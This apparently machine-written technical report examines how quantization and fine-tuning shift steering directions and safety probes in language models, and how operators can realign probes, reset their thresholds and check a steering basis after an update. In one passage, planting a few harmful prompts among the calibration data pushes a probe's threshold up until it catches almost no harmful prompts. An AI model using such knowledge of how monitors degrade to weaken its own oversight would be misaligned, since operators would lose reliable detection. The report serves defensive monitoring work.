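At the precisions operators commonly use, quantization seems to disturb steering directions and probes less than fine-tuning does. In the largest comparison so far, steering directions turned by less than 9 degrees at 8 bits and less than 20 degrees at 4 bits, whereas SFT turned the evaluation-awareness direction in OLMo 3 by 34 to 44 degrees. But the evidence covers only a few behaviours in models with at most 9 billion parameters, and quantization can damage a model while leaving its steering directions almost intact.

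### Scale, round and restore

Quantization replaces each weight with a nearby value on a coarse grid. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, uses the simplest method, which gives each output channel (the weights that produce one output number) its own grid. With $b$ bits per weight, it works as follows:

1. Scale: divide the channel's largest absolute weight by $2^{b-1}-1$, which is 127 for 8 bits and 7 for 4 bits. The result is the step size $s$.
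2. Round: divide every weight by $s$ and round to the nearest whole number. The computer stores these whole numbers and one $s$ per channel.
3. Restore: multiply each whole number by $s$ when the model runs.

For a channel with four weights, the step is 0.50/127 = 0.0039 at 8 bits and 0.50/7 = 0.071 at 4 bits:

| Original weight | Stored at 8 bits | Restored | Stored at 4 bits | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
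| 0.50 | 127 | 0.500 | 7 | 0.500 |
| −0.31 | −79 | −0.311 | −4 | −0.286 |
| 0.12 | 30 | 0.118 | 2 | 0.143 |
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.020 | 0 | 0 |

Quantization moves each weight by at most half the gap between adjacent levels, but at 4 bits that is enough to round the smallest weights to zero. NF4, a common 4-bit format, reduces the typical error by spacing its 16 levels unevenly to suit normally distributed weights.

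### Large changes with no target

These errors can be larger than the updates discussed earlier. In Duan's diagnostics for Gemma-2-2B, the cosine between original and restored weights averaged 0.9999 at 8 bits and 0.9805 at 4 bits, which implies relative changes of roughly 1.4% and 20%. Simple 4-bit rounding changes the weights slightly more than the SFT stages that Shiromani measured, and 8-bit rounding changes them about ten times as much as RLVR did.

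Rounding weights to 4 bits is among the largest updates by size, but the errors probably act more like Shiromani's random weight changes, which altered the output far less sharply than RLVR updates of equal size. Unlike fine-tuning, quantization is meant to preserve the model's outputs, and its rounding errors aren't directed at any particular behaviour.

Subtracting averages to find a direction also helps, because it cancels any shift that rounding causes in both.

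### Outlier channels and activation quantization

Some methods also round the activations, which is harder because a few coordinates, called outlier channels, can be far larger than the rest. If one coordinate is 60 and most are below 1, an 8-bit grid with a single scale has steps of 0.47, and every value with magnitude below about 0.24 becomes zero.

*Steering Under Compression* (Bhandari and Wade, 2026) summarises several remedies. LLM.int8() handles the outlier channels separately, SmoothQuant shifts part of the quantization difficulty from the activations to the weights, and QuaRot rotates the activations to spread large values over many coordinates. If a method rotates the residual stream, the operator has to apply the same rotation to every stored direction.

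Bhandari and Wade left activation quantization out of their experiments, except perhaps in their 8-bit models. They describe these models as having rounded weights and 16-bit activations, but they also describe the method as similar to LLM.int8(), which multiplies most activation columns in 8 bits, according to *One Vector or Many?* (Makarov, 2026). Results at 8 bits are weak evidence about coarser settings, and *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) warns against using perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, to judge the damage from rounding activations.

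### Steering directions at three precisions

Bhandari and Wade ran the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Gemma-2-9B at 16 bits (full precision), 8 bits (INT8) and 4 bits (NF4). They steered reasoning length in all four models and text sentiment in all but Gemma, which needed a much wider range of steering strengths. They repeated the experiment five times for each model and behaviour, with new contrast prompts.

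Within each repetition, the native directions at every precision came from the same prompts, so the choice of prompts can't explain the differences between those directions.

| Compared with full precision | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| INT8 | 0.989 to 0.998 | 4° to 9° |
| NF4 | 0.945 to 0.990 | 8° to 19° |

Under NF4, Llama's directions moved most (16 to 19 degrees) and Gemma's least (8 to 9 degrees). In the toy example from the first section, a frozen direction that is off by 19 degrees would keep 94.5% of its effect when added. Projecting it out would remove 89% of the component along the new direction.

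These percentages are predictions, because Bhandari and Wade always steered each model with its own vector. They showed that native directions stay similar after quantization, but left testing a frozen full-precision vector on a quantized model for later work.

The steering strength needed for a given effect on sentiment ranged from 0.74 to 1.12 times the full-precision value, with no consistent trend. At the low end, an operator who kept the full-precision strength would steer about 35% more strongly than necessary. Some of this spread is probably noise in estimating the strength for each run.

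### What steering costs at equal effect

Comparing models at the same nominal strength could mislead, because one may simply respond more. Bhandari and Wade therefore found the strength $a^*$ at which each model reached the same behavioural effect, usually half of the largest effect at full precision. They defined the cost of steering as

$$\text{cost} = \text{accuracy without steering} - \text{accuracy at } a^*,$$

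with accuracy measured on 200 problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems.

They had planned to use MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, but steering only the last token barely changed accuracy at any strength. The model answers each MMLU question in a single pass, so the vector acted only once. When they steered all tokens, accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.36. An operator who checks a steered model only with multiple-choice questions could miss the same kind of damage.

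At full precision, steering sentiment lowered GSM8K accuracy by 2 to 5 percentage points. The table shows how much this drop changed after quantization, with 90% confidence intervals. Positive numbers mean that steering lowered accuracy more on the quantized model.

| Model | INT8 minus full precision | NF4 minus full precision |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.011 (−0.039 to 0.016) | 0.014 (−0.016 to 0.043) |
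| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.012 (−0.039 to 0.063) | 0.012 (−0.055 to 0.079) |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | −0.024 (−0.070 to 0.022) | −0.080 (−0.135 to −0.024) |
| All three | −0.010 (−0.026 to 0.007) | −0.017 (−0.067 to 0.033) |

Before collecting data, Bhandari and Wade decided to treat two amounts of degradation as equivalent if the whole interval for their difference lay within 0.03 of zero. The combined INT8 result meets that standard, while the NF4 result is inconclusive. They present both results as descriptive because their planned test needed twelve combinations of model and behaviour and they had only three.

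The NF4 average is also less reassuring than it looks, because Mistral lowers it. For Qwen and Llama, steering caused an estimated drop in score about one point larger under NF4, and the intervals include differences of up to 4 points for Qwen and 8 for Llama.

### Mistral lost a third of its accuracy before any steering

Mistral's apparently cheaper steering under NF4 has an unwelcome explanation. These are the GSM8K scores without steering:

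| Model | Full precision | INT8 | NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.911 | 0.906 | 0.877 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.863 | 0.874 | 0.842 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.767 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.545 | 0.480 | 0.365 |

NF4 lowered Mistral's accuracy by 18 percentage points, far more than steering lowered any model's accuracy at full precision in the sentiment tests. The drop appeared again in a separate set of runs, so it is unlikely to be a fluke. Because Mistral's accuracy was already so reduced, steering had less room to lower it further. Gemma lost five points under NF4 according to Bhandari and Wade's figures, although they write that the three models other than Mistral varied by less than four.

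So the quantized model may be worse than the original even if steering degrades both by a similar amount. An operator should first measure the unsteered model at both precisions, to avoid blaming steering for damage that quantization caused.

### Length steering fails abruptly

Steering Qwen towards longer answers gradually increased its median answer length from 203 to 258 tokens as the strength rose from 0 to 40. At higher strengths, answers ran on towards the 2,048-token limit, and eventually none finished properly.

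Steering the models toward shorter answers hardly worked. Answers became at most 12% to 30% shorter before the models suddenly began returning empty ones. The next table gives the range of steering strengths with few or no failures. Because the vectors had length 1, each strength can also be expressed as a share of the average activation length at the steered layer.

| Model | Usable strengths | Largest usable push, relative to activation length | Best shortening |
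|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −40 to 40 | 15% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −6 to 8 | 85% | 30% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | −4 to 4 | 38% | 27% |
| Gemma-2-9B | −200 to 200 | 50% | 12% |

The nominal limits differ by a factor of 50 between Mistral and Gemma, but the relative pushes are much closer, at 38% and 50%. Most of the difference in nominal limits therefore comes from the two models having activations of different sizes.

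Quantization left these curves and their breaking points broadly unchanged. But with only about ten prompts at each strength, the experiment could have missed a small shift. On Llama and Mistral, the usable range ended about one tested strength before failures began, so a small shift could turn a working setting into one that produces empty answers. An operator who steers length should track failed answers as well as average length.

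The failures also undermined the planned comparison of capability loss. When every answer failed, the method recorded a length of zero and treated this as the strongest effect. Bhandari and Wade then excluded steering strengths at which more than 10% of answers failed. Even after this change, Llama's average capability loss was 0.021 at full precision and 0.231 under INT8, where the standard deviation was 0.327. These results are too unstable to show whether quantization increases the capability loss from length steering.

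### A full-precision vector on a 4-bit model

Makarov ran the test that Bhandari and Wade had deferred, using the base versions of Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B. The steering vector was the average activation for 2,000 non-toxic comments minus the average for 2,000 toxic ones. Makarov applied the full-precision vector unchanged to the NF4 model, then compared it with a vector fitted on the NF4 model. Each model continued 3,000 prompts that tended to provoke toxic text, and a classifier scored the continuations.

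The frozen and native vectors did not differ significantly in how much toxicity they left at any of the three strengths. This was not a formal test of equivalence, but the 95% intervals rule out extra toxicity from the frozen vector of more than 14% of the amount that remained after steering at full precision. At the highest of those strengths, steering cut average toxicity from 0.167 to 0.025 in Gemma and from 0.213 to 0.050 in Granite, so the frozen vector would lose less than 5% of that reduction.

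Makarov also tested a method that gives each token its own mixture of vectors. It removed 88% to 92% of the quantized models' toxicity, with or without refitting. A third method steers nearly all tokens alike, using a vector derived from clusters of activations. In four of six comparisons, it left more toxicity when refitted than when frozen. Makarov refitted it only once, and its vector changes a lot with any refit, even at full precision, so refitting is not always an improvement.

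The geometry is consistent with the results from the larger models. Refitting under NF4 moved the simple vector by 11% to 13% of its length, turning it by at most about 7.5 degrees. Makarov estimates that this shift is at most about 1.5 times the change expected from fitting the vector on entirely new comments. Refitting under INT8 moved it by only 2% to 3%.

These results cover one behaviour, short continuations and two small base models, so refusal in a larger chat model could respond differently. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) provides some encouraging evidence. In two Llama chat models, the best layer and token position for extracting the refusal direction stayed the same under both quantization methods tested, but changed in four of five models compressed by pruning, which deletes weights.

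Quantization can change a model's baseline behaviour even when steering still works. NF4 quantization alone made unsteered Granite 12% more toxic, so an operator aiming for a fixed final level of toxicity may need a higher steering strength.

### How far quantization moves the activations

Raju measured drift in 16 language models after quantization, using the same scores as for the base and instruction-tuned pairs. The last row below shows the average result for the 23 pairs.

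| Change | Shesha | CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 | 2.1% | 1.4% | 5.3% |
| NF4 | 6.2% | 4.2% | 9.7% |
| Base to instruction-tuned | 25.1% | 12.9% | 15.0% |

The paper's main text gives lower Shesha figures for quantization (0.74% for INT8 and 3.6% for 4 bits) without explaining the difference. Even with the higher figures, NF4 caused about a quarter as much drift as instruction tuning by Shesha and a third as much by CKA. By Procrustes, which is more sensitive to weak patterns, NF4 caused almost two thirds as much, probably because many small rounding errors disturb those patterns.

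Instruction tuning is a large update, so this comparison may overstate quantization's advantage. Light fine-tuning is a fairer comparison, and the evidence on it comes from frozen probes. In Duan's benchmark, the probes degraded far more often under LoRA and QLoRA than under any type of quantization. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also reports much larger losses from small refusal fine-tunes than from quantization alone.

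### Feature damage that perplexity misses

Duan's study of sparse autoencoders is the strongest evidence against treating quantization as harmless. Duan took autoencoders made for the full-precision versions of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B and applied them unchanged to quantized versions run on the same text. For each feature, Duan calculated the correlation between its activations before and after quantization. The study classified a feature as surviving if the correlation was above 0.9 and as damaged if it was below 0.5.

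| Bits | Change in Gemma's perplexity | Gemma features that survived | Gemma features damaged | Pythia features that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0% | 98.3% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 0% | 86.3% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 0% | 62.4% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 5.9% | 38.0% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 54.7% | 14.5% |

Perplexity alone would not have shown how many of Gemma's features fell below the survival threshold after quantization. At 7 bits, almost a fifth did, even though perplexity decreased, which suggests a better model. At 6 bits, nearly half did, while perplexity rose by only 4%.

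Yet the mismatch matters less at the precisions used in the steering studies. At 8 bits, nearly all features survived. At 4 bits, most did not, but perplexity also rose by 46%, which is easy to notice. Duan also used simple rounding, which is cruder than NF4, and frozen probes barely lost accuracy under NF4.

The perplexity figures look doubtful. Before quantization, Gemma's perplexity was 459, while Pythia's was about 68, even though Pythia is about 30 times smaller. With a longer context, Gemma's was still 46. Perplexities are hard to compare between models that split text into tokens differently, but the larger model would be expected to have the lower perplexity, and such a large gap in the opposite direction suggests a problem with the main Gemma test. Pythia's features decline in a similar way, so the feature damage is probably real, but the apparent improvement at 7 bits is less reliable.

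Quantization can make individual features noisier while barely changing a steering direction. Suppose rounding adds random noise half as large as a feature's normal variation. The correlation between the feature's values before and after rounding falls to 0.89, so the feature no longer counts as surviving. But if the noise is independent across prompts, averaging over 200 prompts makes it about 14 times smaller, and a direction calculated from those averages would hardly change.

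An operator who builds a basis from individual autoencoder features doesn't benefit from this averaging. Some features are also much more vulnerable than others. At 6 bits, 92% of the Gemma features in the top quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 5% of those in the bottom quarter. An operator can measure the peaks before quantizing the model and test the features with the lowest peaks first.

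Combinations of features may be even more fragile. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) found that heavily quantized small models could still write rare words that they could no longer define. It suggests that a definition requires many features at once, so slight blurring in each adds up, but it doesn't test this explanation. Duan didn't steer with any of the blurred features either, so it is still unknown how much damage a feature can take before it stops controlling behaviour.

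## How can a steering basis be repaired or recalibrated after an update?

An operator can respond to an update in five ways. The table lists them from cheapest to most expensive for a probe.

| Response | What it needs | What it can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Recheck the old settings | The new weights and stored test prompts | Nothing, but it shows whether a repair is necessary |
| Reset a threshold or strength | Benign prompts for a threshold; steered answers and a way to score them for a strength | A shift in scores or a change in response |
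| Fit a realignment map | Activations from both versions on the same unlabelled prompts | A rotation or stretch of the activations |
| Refit the direction at the same layer | Labelled examples or contrast prompts | Information that has moved within the layer |
| Rebuild the basis | Labelled examples, plus new searches over layers and strengths and new cross-talk measurements | A behaviour that has moved to other layers |

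Only the realignment map requires the old weights, and an operator who stored the old activations can fit it without them.

Refitting a steering direction often takes less data than realigning the old one with a map between the two models' activations. An operator who kept the contrast prompts can extract a new direction by running a few hundred of them through the new model, while a good map may need thousands of paired activations. Labels that describe a prompt, such as whether it is harmful, stay valid after an update, so only labels that describe the model's own answers have to be collected again. A map is therefore most useful to someone who has the vectors but not the data behind them, or who has many directions at one layer, since one map converts them all.

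### A probe and a steering vector need different conversions

Suppose an affine map relates the activations of the two versions at one layer:

$$h_{old} = A\,h_{new} + b$$

Here $A$ is an invertible matrix and $b$ is a constant vector. The conversion rules below follow from this assumption, not from experiments.

A probe with weights $w$ computes

$$w^\top h_{old} = (A^\top w)^\top h_{new} + w^\top b.$$

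On the new activations, the probe's weights therefore become $A^\top w$, and its threshold falls by $w^\top b$.

Steering adds a vector $v$ to the old activation:

$$h_{old} + v = A\,(h_{new} + A^{-1}v) + b$$

So the steering vector becomes $A^{-1}v$, and the constant $b$ does not affect it. The two rules agree for every vector only if $A^\top = A^{-1}$, meaning $A$ is orthogonal (a rotation or reflection).

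If $A = \text{diag}(1, 0.5)$, the new model stores the second coordinate at twice its old size. Suppose the probe and the steering vector are both $(1, 1)$ before the update. The probe becomes $(1, 0.5)$, because its weight on the doubled coordinate must halve to give the same output. The steering vector becomes $(1, 2)$, because a push along that coordinate must double to have the same relative effect. The cosine between the two vectors is now 0.8, which puts them 37 degrees apart.

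This matters if real drift includes stretching as well as rotation. In Dingeto's small models, the drift did include stretching, since correcting for rotation alone recovered only about half of the probes' lost accuracy.

Removing a direction involves both rules, because it first reads the component along $d$ and then subtracts it. After the update, the operator has to read with $A^\top d$ and subtract along $A^{-1}d$:

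$$h'_{new} = h_{new} - A^{-1}d\,\left[(A^\top d)^\top h_{new} + d^\top b\right]$$

Someone who stored a single vector for both purposes now needs two.

A difference between average activations follows the steering rule, so if the map is accurate, $A^{-1}v$ should match the direction the operator would get by running the original contrast prompts through the new model. An operator who still has the prompts for a few behaviours can use them to check the map before applying it to the other behaviours.

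Inverting a fitted map is risky because if the fit wrongly shrinks a weakly active direction to a tenth of its size, the inverse multiplies it by ten. Fitting a second map from the old activations to the new ones, and multiplying the steering vector by the second map's matrix, is safer. Even a perfect map reproduces only the change in activations at that layer, and later layers may still respond to it differently.

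### Unlabelled realignment restored every stale probe in one benchmark

Duan tested realignment on 216 cells from the benchmark of frozen probes. For each model, update and layer, Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the model before and after the update, fitted one map from the new activations to the old, and applied the frozen probe to the mapped activations. Duan planned three more demanding repairs in case this failed: recalibrating the scores, fitting a small classifier with a few labels, and retraining the probe. A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or raised AUROC above 0.70.

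Of the 216 cells, 105 needed no repair. Realignment repaired the other 111, so Duan never needed the more resource-intensive methods. Privacy probes accounted for 51 of the repaired cells, harmfulness for 27, high stakes for 24 and refusal-compliance for 9.

The success criterion is lenient, because a probe that fell from 0.99 to 0.69 would count as repaired at 0.71, but the recoveries were much larger than it requires. Privacy probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15, and realignment returned them to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Harmfulness probes ended slightly above their original score. Random rotations and maps fitted on mismatched pairs made the probes much worse, which suggests that the gain came from matching the two versions correctly.

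The test covers only two models and light fine-tuning. According to Shire and Kim, *Fighting the drift* found a less consistent benefit across whole post-training stages of OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B. Realignment closed much of the gap, but sometimes left the probe worse than a refitted probe, or even the frozen one.

### A realigned probe can still have the wrong threshold

Duan judged repairs by AUROC, while Shire and Kim measured the false-positive rate at the old threshold after realignment. Duan doesn't specify how to fit the map, so Shire and Kim tried both ridge regression, which finds the best linear fit while penalising large entries, and the Procrustes method, which allows only a rotation or reflection.

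Under Duan's criteria, no probe was stale before realignment, and neither method damaged the ranking of prompts enough to make one stale. The false-positive rates were much worse. The table counts the cases in which the rate was off by a factor of more than 1.5 in either direction.

| Updates | Off target after ridge regression | Off target after Procrustes |
|---|---|---|
| Public updates, first phase | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
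| Public updates, second phase | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| LoRA fine-tunes | 9 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

Ridge regression evidently made some thresholds worse. In the second phase, the false-positive rate stayed within a factor of 1.5 of its old value after six of the nine updates, without any repair.

The amount of data probably explains part of this. Shire and Kim fitted these maps on about 1,000 benign prompts, which is too few to determine a full linear map between activations with thousands of entries. The ridge penalty shrinks whatever the data leave undetermined. Dingeto, by contrast, had about 7,000 pairs for activations with 256 entries. If shrinkage narrows the spread of scores by a fifth around an unchanged average, a threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless prompts flags only about 0.2%, even though the ranking stays the same. Shire and Kim tested two predictions based on shrinkage and only one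 held, so this explanation remains uncertain.

Duan's result is therefore compatible with Shire and Kim's. Realignment can restore a probe's ranking, but the operator should then reset the threshold using the realigned scores.

### Resetting the threshold

To reset a threshold, the operator runs stored benign prompts through the new model and chooses the score cutoff that flags the intended share of them. Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 prompts for each of the nine first-phase comparisons. The average false-positive rate was between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target, and between 0.96 and 1.02 times with fresh benign prompts from the same source.

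Resetting the probe restores the false-positive rate but not necessarily the detection rate. After the update from Mistral-7B v0.1 to its Instruct model, the reset probe flagged 35% of harmful prompts, down from 40% before. In the other models, the detection rate stayed close to its old level or rose.

The operator has to keep the prompts, since their old scores alone are no use on a new model. The prompts must also resemble those used to set the original threshold. Shire and Kim report that, in *The base case*, matching the old threshold's decisions on benign prompts from a different population left the rate off target.

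The prompts used to reset the threshold must also be free of planted harmful prompts. With a 1% target and 1,000 prompts, an attacker who adds ten harmful prompts with very high scores can push the threshold above the score of every benign prompt. In this attack, the reset probe caught only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts. Planting just five prompts reduced detection by at least 10 percentage points in four of the nine comparisons.

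Resetting a probe's threshold from live traffic avoids storing prompts, but it makes the probe less sensitive when attacks become more common. Shire and Kim tried keeping the threshold at the same rank among users' prompts before and after the update. This worked when 1% of the traffic was harmful both times. When the harmful share rose to 5%, detection fell to between 20% and 32%, depending on the model and dataset. At 25%, it fell below 7%.

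They also tried recalculating the mean and spread of every activation coordinate while keeping the probe and threshold fixed. When they used the probe's original training prompts, half of which were harmful, the false-positive rate was 1.01 to 1.71 times the target, but with live traffic that was 99% benign, it was about 5 to 24 times. This is probably because the original average lay midway between harmless and harmful prompts, so replacing it with an average over mostly harmless prompts makes an ordinary harmless prompt look borderline.

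### Predicting failures before running the new model

An operator with hundreds of probes may not be able to recheck them all at once. Duan trained models to predict how much AUROC each probe would lose, using only information available before testing it on the updated model. The inputs included the property, the layer, the type of update, the probe's original accuracy and geometric measures such as the distance between the two class averages.

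Duan compared these predictors with lookup tables, which use the average loss in similar past cases. The scores below are rank correlations between predicted and actual losses on data left out of training.

| Left out of training | Best lookup table | Best trained predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| One type of update | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| One property | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| One model | 0.64 | 0.67 |

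The predictor can help operators decide what to check first. An operator with time to recheck only 30% of the cells would find as many as 38 percentage points more of the large drops by using its ranking than by using a simpler one.

The predictor can't be used to certify that a particular probe still works. The best version's average error was 0.024, which is large compared with the median LoRA loss of 0.037. Its advantage over the lookup tables was smallest for an unseen model, which is the situation most new users would be in. It also predicts losses in AUROC, which barely changed in the public updates that broke Shire and Kim's thresholds. Duan likewise writes that prediction "must not replace" measuring the probe again.

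### Can a map carry steering as well as reading?

All the realignment tests so far used probes. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) used affine maps to transfer steering vectors between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which are two sizes of one model family rather than two versions of one model. They recorded both models' activations on the same text, using ten million tokens for the base models, and fitted a map from one model's activations to the other's.

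In their refusal test, they extracted a direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, converted it and used it to steer the other model. GPT-4.1 then rated whether the answers to harmful prompts were harmless. The converted vector had about the same effect as the native one, whether it was converted from the small model to the large one or the reverse. Each point on the response curve averaged only 15 answers, so the test could have missed moderate differences.

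They also compared converted and native vectors on the multiple-choice tasks of Tan and colleagues. At each steering strength, the large model's preferences under the two vectors were highly correlated across questions. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the model's preferences differed between questions even without steering, so a converted vector that did nothing could still produce a high correlation. The small average difference between the two sets of preferences is more informative, though at low strengths a vector with no effect would also produce a small difference.

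Bello and colleagues converted each vector $v$ to $Av + p$, where $p$ is the map's constant offset. A steering vector is a difference between activations, so by the derivation above the offset should cancel, and an operator should leave it out. Including it can distort the result. For example, if $Av = (1, 0)$ and $p = (0, 1)$, then $v$ becomes $(1, 1)$ and $-v$ becomes $(-1, 1)$, so two opposite vectors become perpendicular.

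The refusal result suggests that a map could also repair steering after an update, since two versions of one model are usually more alike than two models of different sizes. But Bello and colleagues note that Oozeer and colleagues (2025) reported mixed or negative results with affine maps and mainly used a nonlinear one. A converted vector needs the same behavioural tests as any other.

### Keeping a basis stable in advance

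Developers who control the training can try to prevent a direction from moving. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) describes ProCon, a method for stabilising the refusal direction during instruction tuning. It adds a loss term that constrains projections onto that direction. The researchers measure drift as the angle between the current and original directions at each layer. An extended version of ProCon adds a warm-up phase and more varied training data.

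But a stable direction does not guarantee stable behaviour. Glass and colleagues found that refusals returned after SFT even though the steering edit remained in the weights. A developer who uses such a constraint should still steer the trained model and measure its behaviour.

Dingeto's extra loss term, by contrast, keeps chosen words readable without holding any direction fixed. On Pythia-160M, applying it to 64 words raised the language-modelling loss by about 0.01 nats, which could have been due to chance. For 512 words, the loss rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, though the extra term also had ten times the weight in that run.

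An operator who doesn't control the training can build a probe that depends less on the model's coordinates. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos describe each prompt by its angles to a fixed set of 300 or 600 example prompts, called anchors:

$$s(x, a_i) = \arccos\left(\frac{h(x)\cdot h(a_i)}{\|h(x)\|\,\|h(a_i)\|}\right)$$

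The probe takes as input the angles between an activation and the anchors' activations, instead of the activation itself. After an update, the operator runs the anchors through the new model and recalculates the angles, which requires no labels or fitted map. Rotating the activations or scaling them uniformly doesn't change the angles, but shifting them all by the same vector or stretching them unevenly can.

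To avoid choosing a layer, Bakker and Louizos join the activations from all layers into one vector before calculating the angles. They trained probes on safety data for Qwen2.5-3B and 7B, then fine-tuned the models on refusals with LoRA and QLoRA. According to Shire and Kim, the anchored probes held up better than standard ones, which lost an average of 5 to 10 points of AUROC under LoRA.

The method even worked between separately trained models. Anchored probes transferred well between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, whereas standard probes performed at chance, although the two models' activations have the same number of dimensions. Across the tasks tested, transferred anchored probes kept on average at least 85% of their advantage over chance. But a transferred probe for whether a maths answer would be correct scored only 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, compared with about 0.79 for a probe trained on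 that model.

Anchored probes still need a threshold check. When Bakker and Louizos moved probes between models, detection at a 10% false-positive rate fell more than would be expected from AUROC. Anchoring also doesn't provide a steering vector, since an operator can't add an angle to the residual stream.

### How developers build and recalibrate monitors

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, they say that their findings informed the probes deployed in Gemini products.

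They trained each type of probe with 100 random seeds and kept the one that did best on validation data. They used the same data to choose its threshold, weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. Repeating this for a new release would be what this report calls refitting with labels, which requires neither the old model nor a realignment map.

The probe's design mattered more than the choice of seed. With a typical seed, the best design had a test error of 0.025, compared with 0.064 for a simple linear probe. A team that has to refit a probe anyway may therefore gain more from improving the probe's design than from preserving the old direction.

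Kramár and colleagues focus on changes in the input, such as longer prompts and multi-turn conversations. Their account is not evidence that developers keep using old probes on new models. Shire and Kim describe that practice as an assumption of their study.

Shire and Kim also describe how Berlin (2026) recalibrates the scores of security detectors in production. This is done on benign examples at each release, so that a given threshold keeps the same false-positive rate. Those detectors have the same problem with shifting scores, although they are not probes inside a language model.

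Kramár and colleagues also combined their probe with a language model that reads the prompt as text. The probe classified the clear cases and passed the roughly 8% of prompts with intermediate scores to the language model. A separate language model like this doesn't depend on the updated model's activations, so an operator could rely on it more while recalibrating the probe.

### A checking procedure for one update

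The following procedure combines the tests above. It assumes that the operator saved the basis and its test prompts before the update.

1. **Fix the inputs.** Use the same prompts, token positions and decoding settings for both versions. If the chat template has changed, run the new weights with both templates to separate its effect from that of the weights.
2. **Measure both models without steering.** Record the target behaviour, general ability and the other behaviours in the basis.
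3. **Check each probe at its threshold.** Count how many stored benign prompts it flags, then test it on labelled harmful prompts from every category that matters. Shire and Kim used 47 to 99 harmful prompts per category for this. If the ranking has held but the false-positive rate has moved, reset the threshold.
4. **Extract a native direction.** Use the original contrast prompts and layer. Compare its angle with the frozen direction, but don't reject the frozen direction on that basis alone.
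5. **Sweep the strength.** Steer with the frozen direction, the native direction and a random direction of the same length. Include zero, negative values and strengths beyond the old setting. Count empty or garbled answers separately.
6. **Compare side effects at equal effect.** Find the strengths at which the frozen and native directions change the target behaviour by the same amount, then test general ability and cross-talk at those strengths.
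7. **Test the basis as a whole.** Apply the combinations of directions used in practice, to catch changes in how they interact.

These invented results show why step 6 matters. The operator is steering a model towards refusal and measuring its accuracy on maths problems.

| Strength | Refusals, frozen | Refusals, native | Accuracy, frozen | Accuracy, native |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 80% | 80% |
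| 2 | 12% | 35% | 79% | 79% |
| 4 | 35% | 70% | 76% | 77% |
| 6 | 55% | 88% | 71% | 74% |
| 8 | 70% | 93% | 64% | 70% |

At strength 4, the frozen direction produces fewer refusals than the native direction, and accuracy is only one point lower. But the frozen direction needs strength 8 to reach 70% refusals, and at that strength it reduces accuracy by 16 points. The native direction reaches the same refusal rate at strength 4 and reduces accuracy by 3 points. Raising the frozen direction's strength would restore the behaviour but lose too much accuracy, so this operator should replace the direction.

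If the frozen direction had matched the native one at equal effect, adjusting its strength would have been enough. If neither direction had worked at any strength, the next step would have been to repeat the sweep at other layers.

Detecting smaller changes takes more prompts. With 100 prompts, a refusal rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and halving that error takes 400 prompts. After any repair, the operator should repeat the relevant tests on prompts that weren't used to fit it, because an overfitted map or threshold will perform better on its calibration prompts than on new ones.
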